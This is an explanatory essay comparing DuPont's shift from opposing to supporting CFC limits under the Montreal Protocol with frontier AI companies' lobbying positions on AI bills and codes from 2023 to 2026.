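# What DuPont's reversal on CFCs predicts about AI companies and regulation

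## How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. For decades manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foam and fluids for cleaning electronic circuits. They also destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American chemical company, made more CFCs than anyone else. It fought limits on them for over a decade, then supported international limits in September 1986. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited ozone-depleting chemicals and, after amendment, phased them out. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

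DuPont's reversal is relevant to frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general AI models. Since 2023 these companies have asked for regulation in general terms while opposing many specific bills, and in 2026 some of them moved towards binding rules. What DuPont's reversal predicts about them depends on why DuPont changed its position, and the people involved gave different reasons.

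### The hypothesis and the spray cans, 1974 to 1978

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s as a safer substitute for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which were toxic or flammable. CFCs did not burn, did little harm to people who breathed them, and were very stable. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. The patents ran out in the 1940s, so by the 1970s CFCs were a bulk commodity, and DuPont's advantage was its size. The largest use was a trivial one, in deodorants, hair sprays and similar products, which took about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

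In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The British scientist James Lovelock had already worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland argued that the molecules are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There they break down and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so the reaction does not use it up and a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light, which would cause more skin cancer and damage crops and marine life. This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

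The two men then called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic sprays. DuPont and other producers paid for academic research into the theory and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger. Arguing against hasty action, a company spokesman estimated that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

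The market moved faster than the politicians, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Johnson Wax, a large consumer-products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and others followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills of their own. Annual releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million by 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

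The federal ban came after that decline had begun. On 17 March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies prohibited CFC propellants in all but "essential" sprays, such as some inhaled medicines. Producers had to stop making bulk CFCs for most aerosols in October 1978, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them in December. Interstate shipment of old stock ended in April 1979. In a later rule, the EPA (1993) estimated that the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95% and total US consumption of CFCs by nearly half. Canada and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. According to *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for controls, the other European countries and Japan refused, so DuPont's foreign rivals kept a market that DuPont had lost at home.

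### The Alliance and the lull, 1980 to 1985

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the EPA proposed extending its controls on CFCs from sprays to other uses and in time banning them. DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of CFC producers and the industries that bought from them. DuPont led the opposition to further controls and argued that any new ones should be international, not American only.

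The Alliance had little to fight. The public thought the spray-can ban had solved the problem, and the Reagan administration, in office from 1981, did not want new rules. The Academy also cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont ended its research on replacements for CFCs. World production of CFCs stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, then began to climb again as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the lost use in spray cans. In 1985 the world made 2.28 billion pounds, about 30% of it in the United States.

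That year DuPont held about half of the US CFC market and about a quarter of the world market, and it was the only large producer with a strong position in the United States, Europe and Japan. Yet CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, or about 2% of the company's sales. Few companies facing the loss of a product have had so large a share of its market while depending so little on it for revenue.

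Two events in 1985 ended the lull. In March, governments agreed the Vienna Convention, a framework for negotiating limits later. In May, the British scientists Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every southern spring. Models had predicted a slow decline over many decades, but this "ozone hole" was larger and had formed faster than they predicted. Scientists argued for some time over whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it.

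### September 1986: a limit on growth

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the science against the new production figures and concluded that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. EPA officials were publicly claiming that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, came to believe strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's internal assessment recommended holding production at its current level, and senior management agreed. The company let the Alliance announce its new position first, in September, and then published its own.

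In a position statement that DuPont circulated with a letter of 26 September 1986, Joseph Glas, director of the division that made Freon, still saw no immediate hazard at current levels of emission. But he argued that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades, so it was "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" in the meantime. He supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention and asked that any further US regulation be consistent with it. He added that replacements could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if someone provided the incentives.

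That position supported a cap on CFCs but no reductions below it. Maxwell and Briscoe nonetheless call it the critical moment of the controversy. They reason that customers in growing markets will not stay with a product whose supply may run short, so a freeze would lead them to look for alternatives, and that the producers knew this. The claim about what the producers knew is an inference, though DuPont officials who talked to the researchers helped inform it. In public, DuPont continued to support only a cap for another eighteen months.

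### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

In the negotiations, the EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred twenty to thirty years. The treaty, signed on 16 September 1987, set a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. Sources differ on the number of first signatories. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) lists the United States and 22 other countries, while Willi and colleagues count 26 countries and the European Community.

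The text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), ties each country to its own 1986 level of production and of consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by closing factories and buying abroad. The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. Three years after signing, in London, the parties replaced its later steps with much harder ones, which UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), from the UN Environment Programme, sets out:

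| Ceiling on CFCs, as a share of the 1986 level | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a freeze) | from July 1989 | unchanged |
| 80% | from July 1993 | dropped |
| 50% | from July 1998 | from January 1995 |
| 15% | none | from January 1997 |
| Zero | none | from January 2000 |

Some of the treaty's other terms mattered as much as the percentages. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban CFC imports from countries that had not joined, so producers in those countries would lose their customers in member countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. Expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Members could then tighten the limits for everyone by a two-thirds vote, if the countries in that majority accounted for at least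 half of total consumption. Any country could also adopt stricter limits on its own.

Although DuPont supported the treaty, a company spokeswoman, Cathy Forte, told the Los Angeles Times in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that there was no need for cutbacks imposed by treaty, because CFCs posed "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont accepted the treaty because it preferred it to a stricter American law, but still maintained that the science justified a limit and no immediate reduction. Similarly, the Alliance praised the rules that the EPA proposed in December 1987 to carry out the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

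### March 1988 and the London amendments

On 22 February 1988 three US senators wrote to DuPont to remind it of its old pledge to stop production if CFCs proved harmful. Richard Heckert, the chairman, answered on 4 March that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the populated northern latitudes. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again to say that the company had decided on "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the chemicals, but he gave no date. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports the exchange. Steed said that testing replacements for toxicity and building the plants would take about five years, and Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, later said production would end at the turn of the century.

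Newspapers called DuPont's change of position in March 1988 a dramatic reversal, and a Harvard Business School case study treated it as the turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe disagree. They argue that management decided in 1986, when it moved decidedly towards replacements, and that the panel's report only sped up the change. A manager at ICI, DuPont's British rival, said much the same at the time. Heckert's letter of 4 March is hard to reconcile with that view, since a chairman whose company had privately settled the matter would have had little reason to send three senators a written refusal. More likely, DuPont chose in 1986 to move to replacements but did not settle how quickly, and in March 1988 it decided to move faster.

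With the largest producer committed, a full phase-out became practical to negotiate. The remaining obstacle was that developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem, wanted money and technology before giving up a cheap and useful chemical. At London in June 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to set up a multilateral fund and promised to ease access to the new technology. Their rejection of compulsory licensing protected DuPont and the other companies developing replacements. The London agreements set 2000 as the end date for CFC production. That November, Congress wrote a similar phase-out into American law, with stricter interim steps.

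### Three explanations and an inequality

DuPont may have supported limits because it expected to sell the replacements, which cost more than CFCs and would sell only if regulation removed the cheaper product. Pielke argues briefly for this view in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. DuPont may also have wanted a single rule for all producers because it expected a strict American rule that would bind it but not its foreign competitors. DuPont itself said that it had promised to act on hard evidence of harm and did so when the evidence came. Maxwell and Briscoe find some merit in each explanation but give most weight to commercial interest. Any explanation must also account for the long delay. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) is a business-school case about why the company did not act in the early 1970s.

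It helps to put the three into one expression. The inequality below is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the writers above. A firm supports a common rule when

R > pD + (1 − p)N

Here R is the firm's profit under a common rule that binds all its competitors, D is its profit under a domestic rule that binds only producers at home, N is its profit with no rule, and p is the firm's estimate of the chance that a domestic rule will come if it resists. The right-hand side is the firm's expected profit if it resists.

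In an invented example, a firm's profit is 100 with no rule, 85 under the common rule and 60 under the domestic rule. If the firm puts the chance of a domestic rule at 0.2, its expected profit from resisting the common rule is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92. This is more than 85, so the firm opposes the common rule. If it puts the chance at 0.5, its expected profit from resisting is 30 + 50 = 80, so it supports the common rule. The firm is indifferent when 100 − 40p = 85, where p is the chance of a domestic rule, which gives p = 0.375. The common rule lowers profit by 15 whatever that chance is, so a company can switch from opposing the rule to supporting it without changing its view of the rule itself.

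Each explanation concerns a different part of the expression. A replacement that the firm can sell raises R. Uneven rules affect p and the gap between R and D. Proof of harm raises p, because legislators respond to it, and may also lower N if customers leave or sue. All of these changes push a firm towards support, so DuPont's switch alone cannot show which of them caused it.

The expression also assumes that the firm's support is enough to bring about the common rule. That was roughly plausible for DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market, but would not be for a small firm. The expression has no term for a firm that gives up profit because its product hurts people, which is close to how DuPont described itself in 1988.

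## What AI companies said and did about regulation from 2023 to July 2026

DuPont had one product to defend and, from 1985, one international negotiation to follow, whereas AI companies have dealt with several legislatures at once. Some of their statements commit them to far more than others. A general call for regulation, which names no bill or binding provision, commits a company to almost nothing. A letter on a named bill is better evidence of a company's position, because legislators can act on it while the text can still change. Election spending shows what a donor will pay for, but the donor is often an executive or investor rather than the company.

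### Warnings and a licensing agency, 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter to AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk signed it, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement does not mention regulation, but a year later committee staff in the California Assembly quoted both documents to argue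 for a state AI safety bill.

Altman had already gone further when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what he would do. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences and enforce safety standards. Licensing is a strong form of binding regulation because it lets a government stop a product before anyone sells it. None of the American state bills on which OpenAI later took a position would have required a licence.

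When Sam Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told senators that continued American leadership would need "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier. The senators' focus had also changed since 2023, when they had mostly asked about safety.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

When Altman toured world capitals in the spring of 2023 to ask for global AI regulation, European officials already held a document in which OpenAI asked them to narrow the draft AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published the document, which Perrigo had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. Under the draft, providers of "high-risk" systems had the heaviest duties and would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and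 human oversight. The question for OpenAI was whether a general-purpose model such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was high-risk in itself or only when used to screen job applicants or mark exams.

OpenAI staff raised this with the Commission at a meeting in June 2022. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, though others could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a generative system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. It thought a separate duty to label AI-generated content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, and wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

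Most of this happened. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It created a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, including risk assessment and disclosure of copyrighted training data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the new category. It is hard to tell how much of the change OpenAI caused, because Microsoft and Google, both much larger, had lobbied for the same thing, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use.

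Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, thought OpenAI was boasting of its safety measures while refusing to let anyone make them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a great deal since. The timing is only a slight defense. The white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before ChatGPT, but in May 2023, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave.

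### California's SB 1047, 2024

The first serious American test of AI companies' stance on regulation was SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and made them liable for catastrophes they could have prevented. The bill drew the fullest set of company positions of any AI bill in the period.

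Anthropic (2024) gave the most detailed answer. On 23 July 2024 it told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill let the state sue a company whose safety plan fell short of a standard, even if nobody had been harmed, and Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the standard should be. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting an internal safety policy and had found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch.

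Anthropic proposed that the state require each large developer to publish a safety plan, let the developer decide what the plan contained, and punish lies about it. If a plan that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even where a criminal had misused the model. The company also asked the legislature to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that cloud providers check their customers, and to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It promised to support the bill only if the legislature accepted every amendment, and said it "may or may not" support a bill that included only some of them.

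The legislature accepted some of Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between its own version and the original. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division but gave some of its powers over auditors to another state agency, and the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. Amodei thought the cost of compliance was manageable for a company like his. He did not say that Anthropic supported the amended bill, so its position is best described as neutral, leaning in favour.

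OpenAI sent a letter marked "OPPOSE" on the same day. In it, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that risks such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security and should therefore be covered by federal rules, not a "patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI, 2024). He added that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. That was nearly right, though Kwon did object to state bodies enforcing the safety plans. He said little about whether the plans themselves were a good idea.

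Kwon answered the charge that OpenAI opposed regulation as such by listing federal measures the company supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. The others would have widened researchers' access to computing and paid for AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have placed a duty on OpenAI.

Both companies thought the federal government was the better regulator, but they differed over whether it would act. Amodei wrote that serious misuse could be possible within one to three years and that he feared Congress would not legislate in time, which made an imperfect state law worth having. Kwon's letter does not estimate when a federal law might come.

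Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an Assembly committee listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". The Nation (2024) said in mid-August that both companies had publicly opposed the bill. ThePrint reported Meta's warning that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. LAist found that the long letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft contained little about the protections for employees who report dangers, which were among the least costly parts of the bill.

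Investors were more outspoken. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's technological position.

Musk, by contrast, endorsed the bill more plainly than any other head of a large developer. On 26 August, before the Assembly voted, he posted on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. He spoke for himself, but he controls xAI, which would have had to comply.

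Trade groups did much of the remaining lobbying. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to associations that were, though it noted that members don't necessarily share every position their association takes. DuPont had likewise lobbied through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, reports that his reasons included the danger of fragmented rules and the need for federal coordination. OpenAI's argument was similar. Newsom also objected that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

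### OpenAI asks for one rulebook, 2025

In March 2025, in response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, OpenAI proposed that the federal government relieve AI companies of state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. A federal override of state law is called preemption. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress that summer, which left California free to try again.

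Newsom had by then commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of academics, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. On 11 August Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the governor a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane 2025). Without naming SB 53, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI would have met this condition immediately, since Lehane noted that it intended to sign the code and had already committed to federal testing.

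Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that need secret information. He said Chinese developers would ignore California's law and benefit from the burden it put on American developers. He asked California to exempt small developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford to follow, and he warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which is notorious for delaying construction.

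Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the EU code, one of the substitutes Lehane proposed, obliges its signatories to write safety frameworks and reports on their models but not to publish them in full, and publication was the main thing SB 53 would add. It concluded that Lehane wanted a free pass. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, argued that the company could hardly claim to want federal leadership when it had never set out principles for a federal law. He suspected its real aim was fewer bills.

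Lehane's letter can be read more charitably. A company that must report similar facts in different formats to several governments has a real complaint, and he offered to be the first to sign a "California Approach" built on the same standards. But he asked California to recognize a promise to comply with rules elsewhere, and he did not propose that the state first check whether those rules were as strict as its own.

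### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic said it still preferred a federal law, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", the argument Amodei had made to Newsom a year earlier. Newsom signed SB 53 later in September 2025.

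Between Anthropic's hedged letter in 2024 and its full endorsement of SB 53 in 2025, the company's position changed somewhat, but the legislation changed a good deal more, moving toward what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow safety plans that they wrote themselves. It gave them 15 days to report a critical incident, the period Anthropic had proposed in place of 72 hours, and it did not create a Frontier Model Division.

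The comparison only partly supports the company's critics, though. Anthropic's 2024 proposal centred on liability for catastrophes, which SB 53 did not include. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before the company endorsed the bill. In those respects Anthropic accepted a weaker law than it had said it wanted.

Companies that disliked SB 53 mostly did not oppose it publicly under their own names. The opponents named in the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly (2025) were trade bodies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that wanted amendments. Transformer reported that the industry complained mainly in Wiener's office, where companies objected to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. A count of signed letters will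 therefore understate the opposition.

New York's legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that the company had no official position and worried that the text was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it and repeated that they would prefer a national standard.

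The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, gives signatories an agreed way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

### Election money

In August 2025, two super PACs launched to influence AI law by spending on elections. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up one for California. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, backed the other, Leading the Future, which announced more than $100 million in commitments at its launch.

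Transformer described the purpose of both as discouraging AI regulation at all costs. Leading the Future states a narrower aim, a single national framework that would override state rules, and *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes its spending in those terms. Either description fits the group's announcement in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

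In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard to replace them. The donation came after Leading the Future's launch and was at most a fifth of that group's launch commitments.

Anthropic gave as a company, so the gift is evidence of its position, just as Meta's committee is evidence of Meta's. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI could truthfully say that the committee he funded was not its own. But he is OpenAI's president, and the committee's goal of one national rulebook was the same one OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March. Transformer, citing Politico, noted that OpenAI had also spent the previous year hiring more than half a dozen lobbyists with ties to the Democratic Party, which governs California.

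### Most support came after the text was settled

The table below lists AI companies' positions on named measures in chronological order, with a column showing whether legislators or officials could still have changed the text.

| Company | Measure | Position | Date and form | Text still open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | opposed its high-risk provisions | September 2022, white paper | yes |
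| OpenAI | SB 1047 | opposed | 21 August 2024, letter | yes |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | neutral, after asking for amendments | 23 July and 21 August 2024, letters | yes |
| Google | SB 1047 | opposed unless amended | summer 2024, letter | yes |
| Meta | SB 1047 | opposed | summer 2024, letter | yes |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | SB 1047 | supported | 26 August 2024, post on X | yes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | EU code of practice | supported | summer 2025, signature | no |
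| xAI | EU code of practice | supported the safety chapter only | summer 2025, signature | no |
| Meta | EU code of practice | opposed | July 2025, public refusal | no |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | no public position on the bill in its letter; asked for another way to comply | 11 August 2025, letter | yes |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | supported | 8 September 2025, post | yes |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | no public position, then supported | June and December 2025, statements | only in June |
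| OpenAI | RAISE Act | supported | December 2025, statement | no |

Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk had each signed one of the two warnings of 2023. SB 1047, the first major American bill on the subject, would have turned their concern into binding law. OpenAI and Google opposed it, Anthropic at first withheld support and then leaned in favour, and Musk supported it. So two of the four signatories' companies opposed the bill, but four is a small sample, and a person can fear a danger and still think a particular bill is bad.

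OpenAI's record is more informative because it covers five measures. While legislators were still writing the rules, OpenAI tried to narrow the AI Act, stop SB 1047, and have its other commitments accepted in place of California's requirements. It supported the EU code and the RAISE Act only once their texts were final, when its support could no longer affect them and refusing would have lost it some goodwill. It made general calls for regulation throughout this period. The clearest exceptions to this pattern are Musk, who supported SB 1047, and Anthropic, which supported SB 53, both while the legislature still had to vote.

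The companies moved in different directions. Anthropic went from conditional to open support for regulation, and by 2026 was spending money to promote it. OpenAI moved away from binding rules between Altman's two Senate appearances, then accepted some modest ones, and did not change course again until August and September 2026. Google opposed SB 1047 but signed the European code. Meta resisted regulation throughout. Musk's company signed only part of the code, a year after he had endorsed SB 1047.

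However, no company in these cases came to support a text it had earlier rejected. Anthropic became more favorable to SB 1047 after the legislature amended it, and to the RAISE Act after Hochul amended it. The law it endorsed in 2025 was a different, lighter measure than the bill it had hesitated over in 2024. DuPont did something harder in March 1988, when it accepted deep cuts it had refused earlier that month.

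## The view that companies back rules when they can sell the replacement

DuPont had less to lose from deep cuts in CFCs than its long fight against such cuts suggests. Its CFC business earned about 1.6% of sales after tax in the late 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s. At 3%, 1985 sales of $600 million would have earned $18 million. A company can give that up fairly easily if it has something better to sell. The commercial explanation of DuPont's reversal is that it expected to have such a product.

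### A poor product and an expensive successor

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the thin profits to the loss of the American aerosol market, which left US producers with factories too large for the remaining demand. DuPont cut its costs and gave large buyers heavy discounts, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

The industry later chose two families of chemicals to replace CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but do far less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Both are harder to make than CFCs, and projections at the time put their price at five to ten times that of the common CFCs. While CFCs were on sale, almost nobody would pay that much for a refrigerant that cooled no better. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, wrote afterwards that replacements "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

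A rule against CFCs would turn this drawback into an advantage. Making the new chemicals took difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, so only a handful of large companies could enter the market. Each planned to concentrate on certain compounds, which would limit competition further. DuPont could then sell smaller volumes at higher prices and better margins. Customers would probably accept the higher prices because refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. They cared more about timing, since a sudden switch would make their existing equipment obsolete.

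Maxwell and the political scientist Kenneth Oye had already made a general argument of this kind in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell 1994). They argued that environmental rules work best when the regulated companies benefit from them. If the companies gain and many other people each bear a little of the cost, the companies lobby for the rule and it tends to last. They call this a Stiglerian situation, after George Stigler, an economist who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

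The replacements might have attracted DuPont because they would sell at a higher price, but they were a gamble because customers might buy much less. At five times the price of CFCs, revenue would hold steady if customers bought one fifth of the old volume. At ten times the price, one tenth would be enough. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. If it sold 40% of its old volume at five times the price, its revenue would double from $600 million to $1.2 billion.

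By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in replacements. A 10% annual return on that money would require $50 million a year in profit, nearly three times what DuPont had earned from CFCs. On sales of $1.2 billion, that is a margin of about 4%, which seems modest for a specialty chemical. If customers bought only 15% of the old volume, sales would be $450 million and the margin would have to be about 11%. The profit therefore depended heavily on how many customers stayed with DuPont's kind of chemical, which DuPont could not know in 1986.

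In the earlier invented example, suppose that sales of the replacement raise the firm's profit under the common rule from 85 to 105. The expected profit from resisting is still 100 − 40p, where p is the chance of a domestic rule. That is never more than 100, so the firm supports the common rule even if p is zero. A company in this position would support the rule without any threat of regulation or proof of harm.

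DuPont's CFC patents had expired about forty years before the company turned against CFCs, which contradicts a cruder version of the commercial story, that DuPont changed its position because its patents were running out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the decision, and there is little reason to doubt them on this point.

DuPont expected an advantage in replacements because few companies had the skill and capital to make the newer compounds at a reasonable cost. That advantage did not depend on keeping the compounds' identity secret. According to its 1986 position statement, DuPont had published its research on alternatives in 1980. One of them, CFC-22 (later renamed HCFC-22), was already in large-scale production, though refrigerators and air conditioners would have needed redesigning to use it more widely.

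### What DuPont spent on replacements, and when

If DuPont changed its policy because it had a replacement to sell, its research budget should show that it was preparing one. The pattern of spending over time is clearer than the figures for the 1970s, which are uncertain. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says DuPont spent about $70 million on replacements in the second half of the decade, while a figure of $3 million to $4 million a year would make the total less than a third of that.

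| Period | DuPont's research on replacements | State of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $3–4 million a year, or about $70 million in 1975–79 (Falkner) | spray-can ban under way in the US |
| Early 1980s | none | little prospect of new rules |
| About 1985–86 | about $5 million | ozone hole reported, treaty talks ahead |
| 1986–87 | programme revived, at less than half the company's average rate of research spending | treaty under negotiation |
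| 1988 | over $30 million (Falkner), about the company's average rate | treaty signed |
| 1989 | over $45 million (Falkner) | treaty in force |

DuPont's research spending on replacements rose when a rule looked likely and stopped when it did not. This supports the commercial view's central claim, that replacements had no market until governments made one. But it counts against the stronger version, in which DuPont had a product nearly ready and then lobbied for a treaty to sell it. European producers suspected this in 1986 and feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, but DuPont estimated that year that replacements were still about five years away, and its research budget did not reach the company's normal level until after the treaty.

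People also disagree about how far ahead DuPont was. The economist Thomas Lyon writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that DuPont held a substantial lead in alternatives and gained more than anyone else when the treaty was tightened in 1990. Falkner describes a closer race, with ICI and the French company Atochem also among the leaders. In 1989, DuPont expected to start commercial production of HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, only several months before ICI. A lead that short would have some value in a new market, but hardly enough to explain DuPont's change of policy in 1986.

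The commercial view also does not easily explain what DuPont did in 1980. DuPont already knew of promising compounds then, and CFCs were already a poor business. If it stood to earn more under a common rule than under no rule, it should have wanted a treaty. Instead it fought further controls and dropped the research. The EPA's proposal would have spared foreign rivals, which could explain DuPont's opposition, and DuPont did ask for any new controls to be international. But it used that as an argument against the proposal, and a company that expected to profit from a treaty would have had reason to continue the research.

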